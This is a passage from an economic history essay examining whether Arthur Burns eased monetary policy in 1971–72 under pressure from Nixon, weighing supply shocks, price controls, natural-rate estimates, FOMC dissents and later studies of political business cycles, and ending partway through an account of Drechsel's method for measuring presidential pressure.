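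Consumer prices rose 6.4 percent in the first nine months of 1973, before the oil embargo, so oil cannot have started this wave of inflation, though it certainly made 1974 worse. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) roughly quadrupled its oil price between October 1973 and January 1974, and consumers' energy costs rose 17 percent in 1973 and 21.6 percent in 1974. Another jump in 1979 and 1980 nearly tripled the price of oil.

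When controls ended, companies made the price increases they had held back, so the inflation figures understate the underlying problem in 1972 and overstate it in 1974. Prices of services, which contain little food or fuel, rose 3.4 percent in 1972, 6.2 percent in 1973 and 11.4 percent in 1974. In their study of the controls program, the economists Alan Blinder and William Newton estimated that by February 1974 controls were holding prices outside food and energy 3 to 4 percent below where they would otherwise have been. Prices closed most of that gap within the year.

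Blinder had argued since 1979 that these shocks, rather than money, produced the inflation of 1973 and 1974. He and Jeremy Rudd, an economist at the Fed, restated the case at a conference in 2008. *Discussion of "The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited"* (Bordo and Orphanides 2013) records that it was poorly received. Christina Romer objected that the end of price controls was "just a lagged demand shock", since the price increases that companies had postponed came from earlier overspending. Blinder conceded that it was not a supply shock but said he and Rudd had found no evidence for her explanation.

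Her point matters for judging Burns. If easy money was pushing prices against the ceiling in 1972, the pre-election policy caused some of the inflation that appeared in 1974, however economists classify it. The controls were also Nixon's choice, and Burns had wanted something like them.

The two sides also disagree about why commodity prices rose. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled between October 1972 and October 1973, and lumber and wood pulp prices almost doubled between 1971 and 1974. Barsky and Kilian argue that so many materials could not all have run short by chance, and they attribute the increases to a boom driven by monetary expansion. They think oil prices lagged because companies bought most of their oil on long-term contracts. Rudd accepts that world demand surged in 1972 and 1973, but he argues that price controls had discouraged investment in new capacity and that fear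 of shortages then led buyers to hoard.

A shock to the price of oil or grain raises the general price level once. Inflation persists only if wages and other prices also rise and the central bank supplies the money. Edward Nelson, another economist at the conference, said the Fed had "preaccommodated" the oil shock, because spending was already growing so fast that nobody expected other prices to fall and offset the higher price of oil. Andrew Levin pointed to Germany and Japan, where the 1979 oil shock had smaller and briefer effects than in the United States. Blinder attributed part of the difference to how Germany sets wages. He conceded that better monetary policy might have made the two inflation peaks less steep, but still thought they were largely bad luck.

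### The falling dollar

The United States devalued the dollar in December 1971 and again, by 10 percent, in February 1973, and the main currencies began to float a few weeks later. A weaker dollar raises the price of imports. It also makes American grain cheaper for foreign buyers, whose added demand raises its price at home. The direct effect was small because imports came to only about 6 percent of national output. A 10 percent rise in all import prices would have added little more than half a percentage point to inflation, spread over a year or two.

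The indirect effect was probably larger. Until 1973 foreign central banks tried to stop the dollar from falling by creating their own currencies to buy it. When the United States eased monetary policy, policy therefore eased in Europe and Japan too. Barsky and Kilian found that money growth rose sharply across ten industrial countries in 1971 and 1972, before world prices rose.

The dollar fell again from 1977. Burns (1979), in *The Dollar and the International Monetary System*, noted that central banks had spent more than $40 billion defending it without success. He gave several reasons for the fall, including a trade deficit of $31 billion in 1977, but attributed it mainly to accelerating American inflation. The weaker dollar must in turn have pushed prices up further.

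### How much the pre-election easing can explain

Prices rose 22 percent between December 1972 and December 1974, about 15 points more than if inflation had stayed at its 1972 rate. A rough estimate of how much the election-year easing contributed assumes that each extra percent of money eventually raises prices by one percent, that money growth in 1970 (4.5 percent for M1 and 7.4 percent for M2) was normal, and that money grew throughout 1972 at the pace of the first half. M1 would then have ended the year about 3 percent higher than under normal growth, and M2 about 4 percent, eventually raising prices by the same percentages. That is between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the excess inflation. Including the fast money growth of 1971 raises the share to about a third using M1, or two-thirds using M2.

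The range is wide because economists disagree about which measure of money counts. The baseline also understates inflation in 1972, when price controls were hiding some of it. The calculation leaves out any effect on what people expected, which economists later tried to include in statistical estimates of presidential pressure. Even so, it suggests that the easing was a substantial cause of the first wave of inflation, but not the only one.

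The monetary expansion of 1972 cannot account for the decade's inflation. One burst of money raises the price level and then stops adding to inflation. By 1976 inflation had fallen below 5 percent, and the 1979 peak came seven years after the election, far longer than the usual lag between money growth and inflation. That second wave followed a new oil shock and the monetary easing of 1975 to 1977, when Nixon was out of office. DiCecio and Nelson show that inflation in Britain, where Nixon had no hold over policy, rose and fell in much the same pattern as in the United States and passed 20 percent in both the mid-1970s and 1980.

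The pre-election easing may have done longer-lasting damage by raising expectations of inflation. Once inflation has surprised workers and lenders, they build it into wages and interest rates, and a central bank then has to cause more unemployment to bring it down. Barsky and Kilian date the start of this problem to the late 1960s. Burns and Nixon made it worse, and some of the unemployment of 1982 was a result.

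### "The Anguish of Central Banking"

Burns gave his explanation on 30 September 1979, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Belgrade, later reprinted as *The Anguish of Central Banking* (Burns, 1987). He said the Fed could have stopped the inflation at the outset, some fifteen years earlier, or at any time since, by restricting money enough to strain financial and industrial markets. It had held back, he said, because it was caught up in the same political and philosophical currents as the rest of the country. In his account, Americans had come to expect since the 1930s that the government would guarantee jobs and relieve hardship, and a central bank that restricted money too severely would have been defying the will of Congress. Burns doubted that central bankers could do much about inflation alone. Selgin's *The futility of central banking* quotes his prediction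 that it would persist "until new currents of political thought create a political environment" in which countries could accept the hardship of ending it.

Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation* (2024) describes the belief, common among policymakers of the 1960s and 1970s, that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting slightly higher inflation. DeLong (1997), in *America's Only Peacetime Inflation*, argues that memories of the Great Depression made an inflation like that of the 1970s highly likely sooner or later, and that the Fed gained a mandate to fight inflation at the risk of unemployment only as discontent built up during that decade.

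Selgin objects that Burns was confessing to a lack of will. Volcker showed that will six days after the lecture, and the public and Congress tolerated the result, though they complained bitterly. DeLong's argument partly defends Burns, because by 1979 people had lived through a decade of inflation and were more willing to accept the hardship of ending it. Volcker might not have kept his job if he had tried the same policy in 1972.

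But in 1972 Burns only had to refrain from easing further in an economy that was already recovering, which would have required far less than a Volcker-style squeeze. Several of his colleagues worked in the same political climate and had still doubted the wisdom of more easing in December 1971. Whatever his reasons, they eased because Burns used the discount rate to push them into it, not because of the climate of opinion.

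## Did Burns give in, or did he believe in the policy?

Burns pushed the FOMC toward easier money in the winter of 1971–72, and scholars still disagree about why. Some think he did it for Nixon, while others think he would have done much the same under a president who left him alone. The latter argue that he blamed inflation on unions and large companies, or that he thought the economy had more room to grow than it did, or that he knew nobody in Washington would tolerate tight money. If they are right, Nixon's letters, leaks and promises, though ugly, had little effect on policy.

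### From Fortune magazine to the diary

In July 1974, a few weeks before Nixon resigned, Sanford Rose wrote in *Fortune* that when an FOMC meeting in 1972 was going against Burns, the chairman left the room and came back to say that he had just talked to the White House. According to Rose, the committee then went along with him. Burns denied the story.

Safire described the press leaks from inside the White House in his memoir *Before the Fall* (1975). The political scientist Edward Tufte covered Nixon's pressure on Burns in *Political Control of the Economy* (1978), a book about how politicians time economic policy to elections. Ehrlichman recounted the October 1969 conversation in his 1982 memoir. By then Nixon's efforts were well known, but the insiders who described them had worked for Nixon and knew much more about his motives than about Burns's.

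From the late 1990s, several economists revisited the question, working mainly from Burns's speeches, his testimony and the FOMC's minutes, and many concluded that he had acted on his beliefs. Abrams published his transcripts of the tapes in 2006. Burns's diary became public in 2008, and the historian Robert Ferrell published an edition with commentary in 2010. Abrams and Butkiewicz used more of the tapes in their 2012 article, but their main finding concerns Nixon's motives, not Burns's.

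The best-known arguments that Burns believed in his policy were made before the tape transcripts and the diary became available, as Drechsel (2026) points out about one of them in *Political Pressure on the Fed*. But the tapes are biased too, because Burns had good reason to sound agreeable in the Oval Office, just as he did to sound like an economist at the FOMC.

### The argument that he yielded

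Abrams argues that Burns, who had warned against reckless monetary policy in his 1957 book, should not have wanted a large stimulus a year into a recovery, with inflation already a problem. Abrams asks whether Burns might have sided with Hayes in December 1971 if he had not been tied to Nixon.

Abrams also cites statistical work on other elections. Most studies have found no regular easing by the Fed before presidential elections. Abrams and Plamen Iossifov did find a pattern of easing, but only when the president and the chairman belonged to the same party. That fits Nixon and Burns, though presidential elections are few, and 1972 is so striking that it may account for part of the result.

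Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Fed, also held that Nixon interfered heavily, but he thought Fed officials in the 1960s and 1970s generally felt obliged to support elected governments' spending plans and employment goals. Romer (2005), in *Commentary*, a reply to Meltzer, accepts this for Martin in the late 1960s. Martin understood what caused inflation but failed to stop it, partly because he thought it improper to press his own views when so many around him disagreed. If so, a chairman can defer to a president without being his friend.

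Abrams's reasoning is weak where it relies on Burns's book. Burns wrote it fourteen years earlier, and by 1971 he was saying openly that the economy no longer worked as it had. Better evidence that he knew the danger comes from 1971, when he warned Nixon against flooding the banks with money and later told him that short-term interest rates needed to rise.

### The belief that tight money would not work

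The main alternative, from Hetzel's *Arthur Burns and Inflation* (1998), is that Burns fiercely opposed inflation but thought it arose from special factors that the Fed could do little about. Hetzel calls this a "nonmonetary" view in a passage quoted by the blog New Arthurian Economics (2013). Burns accepted that a central bank could cause inflation by financing government deficits with new money, but not that every inflation began that way. DeLong concludes that the Fed did not try to contain inflation with tight money in the early 1970s because Burns did not think that would succeed.

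Burns expressed doubts about the usual remedies for inflation in settings where he had little to gain by doing so. In a November 1970 diary entry quoted by the Mercatus Center, he wrote that "classical remedies for fighting inflation or recession will simply not do" and that a new illness needed new medicine. On 8 June 1971 he told the FOMC, in minutes that Romer quotes, that monetary policy "could do very little to arrest an inflation" driven by wage costs, and that even much higher unemployment would not slow wages appreciably. He said this before the White House leaks of July and the campaign of letters that autumn. Romer notes that Burns had expressed the same idea many times before he joined the Fed.

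Romer also tested whether the Fed knowingly chose an inflationary policy for political reasons. If it had, its private forecasts should have shown the inflation coming. But during the years of high inflation, the forecasts that the Fed's staff prepared before each FOMC meeting underestimated inflation just two quarters ahead by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and errors of 4 points or more were common in Burns's early years. She concludes that the Fed was working from a bad model of the economy.

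This test is less decisive than it looks. Nixon was pressing Burns, not the staff who made the forecasts. Some of the largest errors must have come from the jumps in food and oil prices and the end of price controls, which would have thrown off the forecasts of even a fully independent central bank.

In *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the U.S. Great Inflation*, Weise (2008) disputes this whole account and reads Burns's speeches as fairly orthodox. In July 1974 Burns told Congress that he had no quarrel with the view that fast money growth had permitted inflation to accelerate, but that harsh restraint would have caused serious financial disorder. Weise also found staff projections that the FOMC received in March 1973, with three paths for the money supply.

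| M1 growth, 1973–74 | Projected inflation, end of 1974 | Projected unemployment, end of 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 5.5% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 6.2% |

The committee could therefore see that slower money growth would reduce inflation but raise unemployment. By Weise's calculation, the staff expected each percentage point taken off inflation to add the equivalent of 6.4 points of unemployment for one quarter. The actual figure was higher, at 8.3, when the Fed tightened in 1974.

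These documents show what Burns and his colleagues knew in 1973 and 1974. They do not negate what he told the committee in June 1971, when he stated the nonmonetary view very plainly. Weise finds it implausible that Burns changed his mind about how inflation works every few years, as Romer's account requires. Romer had already addressed this objection by citing Giorgio Primiceri, in whose model policymakers learn from bad news on inflation and go through a similar sequence of beliefs.

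Burns probably did believe in 1971 that tight money would do little to curb wage-driven inflation. That belief explains why he did not tighten, but it explains less well why he eased so much further that winter. At the end of October he still feared that lenders would become alarmed and push interest rates up, and he would not have had that fear if he thought money had nothing to do with inflation.

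### How much slack the economy had

Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at the Fed, proposed a more forgiving explanation, that Burns may have followed a sensible policy based on the wrong numbers. The most important number was the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate the economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. Nobody can observe it directly. If officials think it is 4 percent when it is really 6, they will treat an economy at full capacity as if it were in a slump.

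Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, measures the effect with a version of the Taylor rule. The economist John Taylor published the rule in 1993 as a simple guide to setting interest rates, so Burns could not have used it, but it serves as a standard for what later economists consider good practice. In Orphanides's version,

federal funds rate = 2 + 2 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2) + 1.5 × (natural rate − unemployment)

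The first 2 is the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. Under the rule, the Fed should raise its rate by a point and a half for each additional point of inflation and cut it by the same amount for each additional point of unemployment. The rule can also be written with the output gap, because Orphanides assumes that each point of unemployment above the natural rate goes with output 3 percent below what the economy could produce.

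In December 1971 unemployment was 6 percent. The outlook for inflation is harder to pin down because of the controls. Consumer prices rose 3.3 percent that year, and Weise puts inflation under the controls at 4 to 5 percent, so 4 percent is a reasonable figure. Orphanides reports that leading policymakers at the end of the 1960s thought 4 percent a reasonable estimate of the natural rate. That implies output 6 percent below capacity, and the rule gives

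2 + 2 + 1.5 × (4 − 2) + 1.5 × (4 − 6) = 4 percent.

The Congressional Budget Office later put the natural rate for 1970 at 5.9 percent, according to Weise. If the figure was still about right in 1971, output was only 0.3 percent below capacity, and the rule gives

2 + 2 + 1.5 × (4 − 2) + 1.5 × (5.9 − 6) = 6.85 percent.

The actual federal funds rate was 4.59 percent on 10 December. Burns's policy was if anything slightly too strict by the 1960s estimate, but more than two points too easy by the later one. On this reading, the error came from the estimate and not from Burns's character.

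The trouble is that economists have recovered several different estimates of what the Fed believed, and they lead to different verdicts.

| Natural rate | Origin of the estimate | Output gap | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | Implied by Fed staff forecasts, 1970–75 (Romer) | −8.7% | 2.65% |
| 4.0% | Policymakers' view in the late 1960s (Orphanides) | −6.0% | 4.00% |
| 5.1% | Implied by the Fed's rate-setting, 1969–79 (Orphanides) | −2.7% | 5.65% |
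| 5.9% | Congressional Budget Office, later estimate for 1970 (Weise) | −0.3% | 6.85% |

By mid-February 1972 the federal funds rate had fallen to 3.43 percent. That was too low by every estimate except the one Romer derived from the staff forecasts, which she describes as rough. Changing the inflation figure by one percentage point would move all four estimates together by 1.5 points. Orphanides's case depends on how policymakers' views of the natural rate changed during the 1970s, which he acknowledges he could not reconstruct.

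In a companion paper, *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2002), Orphanides avoids the problem by using the estimates of potential output that the government published at the time. He fed them into Taylor's rule quarter by quarter and compared the results with what the Fed did. The rule's results stay close to the Fed's actual policy through the 1970s. The official figures overstated the room for growth by about 2 percent of output in 1969 and by more than 10 percent in 1975. Early figures for inflation were also more than a point too low in the two years before prices rose sharply in 1974.

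Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2012), in *Taylor rules and the Great Inflation*, reach the opposite conclusion. They built their own estimates of the output gap from research on full employment published between 1970 and 1977, and found that the Fed did not follow a Taylor rule. Better numbers were therefore in print for at least part of Burns's time as chairman.

The official estimates came from the Council of Economic Advisers, whose members the president appoints. There is no sign that Nixon's Council falsified them, and the goal of 4 percent unemployment dated from the Kennedy administration. But because the Fed's view of the economy came partly from the White House, it could adopt an administration's optimism without anyone pressing it to.

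Orphanides's result also raises a problem for the explicit monetary rule that Abrams calls for at the end of his article to stop politicians from manipulating central bankers. If Orphanides is right, a rule that responded to the output gap would have prescribed roughly the policy that Burns followed.

### What Burns told the committee about politics

Weise searched the FOMC's records and the chairmen's speeches from 1969 to 1981 for the reasons behind each change in policy. He concluded that Fed officials knew easy money caused inflation but thought neither the public nor politicians would tolerate what was needed to stop it. Burns himself repeatedly brought the White House and Congress into the discussion, so he didn't need a dramatic exit like the one Rose described.

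At Burns's first meeting as chairman, on 10 February 1970, the staff offered a choice between continued restraint and a modest easing. Only one member spoke for the easing. Burns then proposed what he called a consensus, which was close to the easier option. Two members objected strenuously that he had misdescribed the majority's view, but he won a split vote. In April he warned that Congress was considering a bill to make the Fed lend directly for housing. He said that if it passed unchanged, the Fed would sooner or later be "in the position of some Latin American central banks".

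On 12 January 1971 Burns asked the committee to make up for a shortfall in money growth. He said the Fed could "strengthen the Administration's confidence in the Federal Reserve", because an administration that doubted the Fed might turn to large spending increases instead. Two months later he told Nixon privately that he had got money growth up to 6 percent, as promised. Burns may have been trying both to prevent bad fiscal policy and to keep his word to Nixon, but nothing in the passages Weise quotes suggests that he told the committee about the promise.

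After the wage and price freeze of August 1971, several committee members believed that the administration would make trouble if interest rates rose above their mid-August level. At the December meeting, Burns noted that M1 was on course to grow at an annual rate of only 0.8 percent over the last four months of the year. He said some people were asking whether the Fed was deliberately working against the president's program. In January 1972 he called the committee together a week early to discuss the money supply, which was unusual. Weise found no change in the economy or the forecasts that explained the early meeting. Burns was due to testify to Congress on 9 February, and he told the members that he would find the figures hard to justify.

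Burns had a stronger case for easing that December than the later record suggests, because the figure he had then was 0.8 percent. Abrams reports that M1 grew at an annual rate of 4.6 percent in the second half of 1971, slower than before but well above zero. The two figures cover different months, and Abrams may have used revised data.

The minutes for 1972 also show that the Committee on Interest and Dividends, which Burns had agreed to chair for Nixon, held back the Fed, because Burns used it as an argument against raising rates. In August he told the FOMC that "there were no political constraints", but added that the Fed was part of the government, that the government had an incomes policy, and that the Fed should not be eager to raise rates. In September, when two members argued for an increase, he warned that his other committee might set guidelines for interest rates and cause a confrontation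 with the executive branch. The FOMC left its target roughly unchanged until the end of the year.

A later draft with the same title, Weise (2009), adds a statistical test and finds that references to politics at FOMC meetings were associated with the stance of monetary policy. The published version, *Political Pressures on Monetary Policy during the US Great Inflation* (Weise 2012), calls political pressure an important contributor to the rise in inflation. *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?* (2003) also finds signs of political pressure in the committee's records under Burns, along with a belief that the Fed could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

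Romer read the same minutes for the early 1970s and saw no sign of a conflict between what Burns wanted and what he advocated. She suspects him of "wishful revisionism" in the 1979 lecture in which he blamed the political climate. The two readings overlap, because Burns argued for expansion with conviction and used politics as one of his arguments. The minutes cannot show whether he cited the mood of Congress because it worried him or because it was a more respectable reason to give than a letter from Nixon.

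Weise's evidence shows that the pressure came from many directions. Both parties in Congress supported the growth program, and one bill in the autumn of 1971 would have created half a million public jobs. But the president could still have made a difference. Weise himself thinks the Fed might have succeeded in its fight against inflation if Burns had not replaced Martin in 1970. At Martin's last meeting, in January 1970, the committee kept policy tight although the economy was plainly slowing. Burns, whom Nixon had chosen, took over within the next four weeks, with no change in the climate of opinion.

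### Dissents and unexplained easing

Each explanation should show up differently in the record. If everyone at the Fed misjudged the slack in the economy, or if the political climate constrained them all equally, Burns and his colleagues should mostly have agreed. Drechsel counted the dissenting votes on the FOMC, using data that Thornton and Wheelock compiled.

| Period | Dissents | For tighter policy | For easier policy |
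|---|---|---|---|
| February 1970 to November 1972 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| December 1972 to July 1974 | 17 | 5 | 12 |

Before the election, nearly all the dissenters on Burns's committee thought policy was too loose, though they had the same staff forecasts as Burns and read the same newspapers. After the election, most dissenters thought policy was too tight, so Burns had moved from the looser side of the committee to the tighter side. Drechsel suggests that Burns may have been doing Nixon a favor before the election.

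The pattern of dissents is suggestive, but dissent was rare. Twelve members voting about once a month for nearly three years cast some 400 votes, and only about one in twenty was a dissent. The total also covers 1970, when the recession gave Burns good reason to ease, and the decisive vote of 14 December 1971 was unanimous. The dissents are evidence against the idea that everybody made the same mistake, but they do not show whether Burns acted out of belief or out of loyalty to Nixon, because colleagues who did not distrust tight money would have objected either way.

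*A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (Romer and Romer, 2004) provides a second piece of evidence. Romer and Romer used the Fed's records to infer its target interest rate around each meeting from 1969 to 1996, then estimated how it normally changed that target in response to its own forecasts. A "shock" is the part of a change that the forecasts don't explain. Drechsel reports that the shock in the last quarter of 1971 was an easing of more than 1.5 percentage points. The federal funds rate fell by about 1.3 points between early October and the start of January, so on this estimate the Fed's usual behavior would have kept the rate steady or raised it a little.

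The method starts from the forecasts officials had at the time, so it allows for honest errors in them. That makes it harder to blame the whole easing on bad numbers. But it compares policy with the Fed's average behavior over 27 years, most of them under chairmen who took a harder line on inflation. If Burns eased because he thought tight money was futile, or because he believed in a lower natural rate than his successors did, that easing would also appear as unexplained. The Romers have listed politics among the causes of such shocks, but Christina Romer, who helped devise the measure, still thinks ideas rather than politics drove policy under Burns.

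The quarrel over incomes policy is the best evidence for Burns's independence, since he could evidently stand up to Nixon in public when he felt strongly. But it is weak evidence that he would also have resisted on monetary policy if he had disagreed. By the time the disputed easing began, in the autumn of 1971, he had made up with Nixon and won the argument he cared about most, so he again had something to lose by opposing him.

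Burns's diary contains no admission that he changed policy for Nixon, and Drechsel, who thinks he did, grants that it holds no "smoking gun". This makes it unlikely that Burns knew he was doing harm and did it anyway. He wrote frankly about his fear of Nixon and his loss of faith in him, so he would probably have revealed any guilt somewhere. But he also left out the most compromising things said in the Oval Office, and he would not have confessed to giving in if he did not think he had.

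### How a loyal official comes to agree

People often act for more than one reason, and they do not always know which one decided the matter. In December 1971 the economic arguments were close enough that a reasonable chairman could have decided either way. In such cases, a small preference for pleasing a friend can settle the decision, and the official can still give an honest economic reason for every step.

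Loyalty can also affect which evidence an official notices in the first place. Burns heard the case for easier money from Nixon, Shultz and Connally far more often than he heard the case against it from anyone he was as anxious to please. He could also choose among respectable measures of the money supply. In December he used the weakness of M1 to persuade the FOMC to ease. In February, when he wanted Nixon to stop complaining, he cited Friedman's view that M2 mattered more. Advocates do this all the time, and it need not be dishonest. But someone who can always find a sound measure to support a convenient conclusion will rarely have to question it. Burns was especially vulnerable to this because, as he had told Nixon, he saw no conflict between good policy and Nixon's political interests.

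Burns's change of emphasis between 29 October and 10 December 1971 fits this account better than it fits belief alone. Pressure from the White House changed a great deal in those six weeks, with only a small change in the economic news.

Several of the explanations are compatible. Burns could have blamed unions for inflation and also overestimated the slack in the economy. Romer argues that these two errors reinforced each other, because officials who thought demand was too low had to find another cause for rising prices, and officials who thought inflation did not respond to slack could keep an unrealistic goal for unemployment however fast prices rose. Either belief would have made it easier to give Nixon what he wanted, because it made the harm look small. Pressure from Nixon is also compatible with pressure from Congress, and each would have made the other harder to resist.

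Other explanations contradict each other. Burns cannot have abandoned his better judgment, as Abrams suspects, if he thought easier money would do little harm. For the same reason, Weise and Romer cannot both be right about what he thought in late 1971, though each could be right about a different year. And if the political climate would have produced the same easing under any president, Burns would not have held back without Nixon.

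Burns most likely refused to tighten in 1971 because of his own beliefs, and Nixon's pressure most likely made the easing that winter faster and larger. How much faster and larger is uncertain, because no record shows what Burns would have done if Nixon had left him alone.

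## Estimates of what presidential pressure does to the economy, 1975 to 2026

Nixon's pressure on Burns is only one case, so economists cannot use it alone to estimate how much such pressure usually harms the economy. They have therefore compared the Fed's behavior across many elections and, more recently, counted presidents' contacts with Fed officials over eight decades.

### Nordhaus's model of the political business cycle

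In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus published a pioneering formal model of how a government can win votes by timing a boom. Drazen (2001), in *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years*, suggests that Nixon's 1972 campaign did as much as any theory to interest economists in the subject. In Drazen's version, the model begins with a simple description of the economy:

output gap = inflation − expected inflation

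Output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. They form their expectations by looking back at past inflation and do not think about what the government is likely to do next. Voters dislike both inflation and a weak economy, and their dissatisfaction in any year is

½ × *a* × (output gap − the gap voters want)² + ½ × (inflation − the inflation voters want)²

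where *a* is the weight they give to output. On election day they judge the government by its record, but they have short memories, so the last year counts far more than the earlier ones.

An invented example shows why this rewards stimulus. Suppose that *a* is 1, that voters want 2 percent inflation and output 2 percent above normal, and that everyone expects next year's inflation to equal this year's. A government that holds inflation at 2 percent forever gets no output gain, and dissatisfaction is 2 every year. If it raises inflation to 3 percent in an election year, output rises to 1 percent above normal and dissatisfaction falls to 1. The next year people expect 3 percent inflation. To bring it back to 2, the government has to push output 1 percent below normal, and dissatisfaction jumps to 4.5. Total dissatisfaction over the two years is 5.5 instead of 4, but the election takes place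 in the year when it is only 1.

In this example inflation rises along with output. Drazen notes that a small change makes the model more realistic. If inflation follows money growth with a delay, voters enjoy the extra output before inflation rises. Nordhaus (1989) restated the model's two main predictions. The first is that governments fight inflation early in their terms and stimulate the economy as elections approach. The second is that, because voters look backward, the political system has a short time horizon and settles at a high rate of inflation.

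The model describes Nixon's thinking well. He remembered 1960, he knew about the lag, and he told Burns in February 1972 that he did not care what happened in April. But it has serious weaknesses as a general theory, which Drazen sets out. Voters who have lived through one such cycle should expect the next and punish the government that tries it. The model also assumes that the president controls monetary policy, but US presidents do not. Nixon needed a cooperative chairman, so the theory should hold only for presidents who have one.

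### Why regular cycles are hard to find

Voters respond to the economy. Drazen cites Ray Fair's study of presidential elections from 1916 to 1976, which found that an extra 1 percent of growth in the election year raised the vote for the president's party by about 1 percent. Voters seemed to look back no more than a year or two.

But those votes are expensive. In *The Price of Popularity*, Golden and Poterba (1980) combined Fair's figures with estimates of how government spending affects output, unemployment and inflation. They concluded that a president had to add about $5.5 billion to the deficit to gain one percentage point of the vote, at a time when the economy produced roughly $2 trillion a year. A point of approval cost about $8 billion, and approval moved by an average of 4.9 points a quarter anyway. With perfect timing and a willing Congress, a stimulus of about $20 billion might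 decide an election as close as the one in 1960. Nixon won in 1972 by far more than such a stimulus could have gained him, though in the autumn of 1971 he could not have known that he would.

Most researchers who looked for the cycle itself did not find it. Drazen's review covers studies of the United States and other rich countries, and he concludes that output and employment do not rise significantly before elections. For American monetary policy the results depend on the period and the measure:

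| Measure | Before about 1980 | After about 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 growth | Faster before elections | No cycle |
| Consumer price inflation | Some sign of a rise after elections | No cycle |
| Federal funds rate | No cycle | No cycle |

Money growth can rise before elections without any fall in interest rates if the government is spending more. Extra spending raises demand for credit and pushes interest rates up, so a central bank that wants to keep rates steady has to supply more money. Drazen builds a new model on this idea, in which politicians time their spending to elections and the Fed passively accommodates them. The model fits part of what happened in early 1972, when Nixon was hurrying his Cabinet to spend, but not the preceding winter, when the federal funds rate fell by almost two points.

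Studies of longer periods have found much the same. The survey *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* describes tests for 1869 to 1929 that found little unusual about output or prices in election years or the years after them. It also reports that Davidson, Fratianni and von Hagen found no consistent cycle from 1905 to 1984, but that economic trends did change before elections when the recent record had been bad for the party in power, such as when inflation or unemployment had been rising. Nixon faced 6 percent unemployment in 1971 and had the motive this finding implies. An average over all elections would hide this pattern, because popular presidents have no reason to risk intervening in the economy.

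Abrams and Iossifov (2006), in *Does the Fed Contribute to a Political Business Cycle?*, used several versions of the Taylor rule to estimate how the Fed normally set interest rates. They found that policy was significantly easier than normal in the seven quarters before an election when the president and the Fed chairman were of the same party. For the 1972 election, those quarters began in early 1971.

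Their data run from 1957 to 2004 and cover only twelve presidential elections, two of them with Burns as chairman under a Republican president. Tempelman (2007), in *A commentary on “Does the Fed contribute to a political business cycle?”*, objected that such a long period hides changes in how the Fed worked. In the data for 1979 to 2004 alone, when Volcker and then Alan Greenspan were chairmen, he found too little evidence to conclude that there was a political business cycle.

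Milani's *Political Business Cycles in the New Keynesian Model* lets the Fed's behavior vary with political conditions in a model of the whole economy. Milani compared pre-election periods with other periods, Democrats with Republicans, and pre-election periods when the president and chairman shared a party with those when they did not. The simple division into pre-election and other periods fit the data best, which gives little support to Abrams and Iossifov. Before elections the Fed became much slower to change interest rates in either direction, perhaps to stay out of the campaign. Milani found some signs of easier money before elections, but not after 1985.

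These studies make it unlikely that the Fed routinely helps presidents win elections. They are much weaker evidence on whether a president can get help from a particular chairman, because the effects of a few determined attempts would be hard to detect in an average. Measuring those effects requires a record of the attempts.

### Eight decades of presidential diaries

A National Archives employee at the White House keeps a minute-by-minute diary of whom the president meets and telephones. Drechsel searched these diaries from Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 to Barack Obama in 2016 for mentions of the Fed and its officials, reading some of the poorly typed ones by eye. He found more than 800 contacts, 92 percent of them with the chairman. The contacts lasted 53 minutes on average, though many were telephone calls of under 15 minutes. In a column about an earlier draft of the paper, Drechsel reported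 that 36 percent were one-on-one and 16 percent took place in social settings such as dinners.

Nixon had 160 contacts with Fed officials in five and a half years, more than any other president, while Bill Clinton had 6 in eight years. The average over the whole period was 3 contacts a quarter. Nixon and Burns had 17 in each of the last two quarters of 1971, more than five standard deviations above the average.

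The count is a rough measure of pressure. It includes church visits and parties but leaves out Nixon's letters, the press leaks, the calls to Wall Street bankers, and everything that Shultz, Connally or Ehrlichman passed on. It would also leave out pressure that a president applied in public. The diaries of Donald Trump and Joe Biden are not yet open, so Drechsel used the less detailed calendars of Fed chairs and counted 9 contacts in Trump's first term and 3 under Biden.

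Contact also does not prove pressure. A president may call the chairman for advice because the economy is in trouble, and the same trouble may lead the Fed to cut rates. Contacts and rate cuts would then rise together even if the president asked for nothing. In the autumn of 1971, for example, Nixon and Burns spent much of their time together on gold, exchange rates and the import surcharge. Drechsel therefore had to separate contacts prompted by economic conditions from the rest.

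### How Drechsel isolates a pressure shock

He used a structural vector autoregression. The "vector" is a list of things measured every quarter, in this case six: the number of contacts, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the general price level, output, government spending and the budget deficit. "Autoregression" means predicting each of them from past values of the whole list, here the previous eight quarters. Whatever the equations fail to predict is a surprise:

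actual value = prediction from the past eight quarters + surprise

This first step removes contacts that could have been predicted from, say, a recession that had already begun. But surprises in different variables often occur together. If contacts jump and interest rates drop in the same quarter, either pressure or bad economic news may have caused both. The "structural" step assumes that a few independent causes, called shocks, lie behind the surprises, and estimates how each shock affects each variable. With six variables there are 36 such effects to estimate, but the data provide only 21 independent facts about how the surprises move together, so many solutions fit equally well.

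To narrow them down, Drechsel added restrictions from outside the data. His sign restrictions define a political pressure shock as one that raises the number of contacts in the same quarter, and lowers interest rates and raises prices in that quarter and the next. Other economists had already used the restrictions on interest rates and prices to identify ordinary changes in monetary policy, so only the restriction on contacts was new.

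Drechsel bases his narrative restriction on the history of Nixon and Burns. In the last two quarters of 1971, the pressure shock must explain more of the unexpected movement in contacts than all the other shocks combined. He justifies this with the tapes, the diary, the FOMC votes and the Romers' estimate of an unexplained easing late that year. He then had a computer generate many possible solutions and kept those that met every restriction. The spread of the remaining solutions shows how uncertain the answer is.

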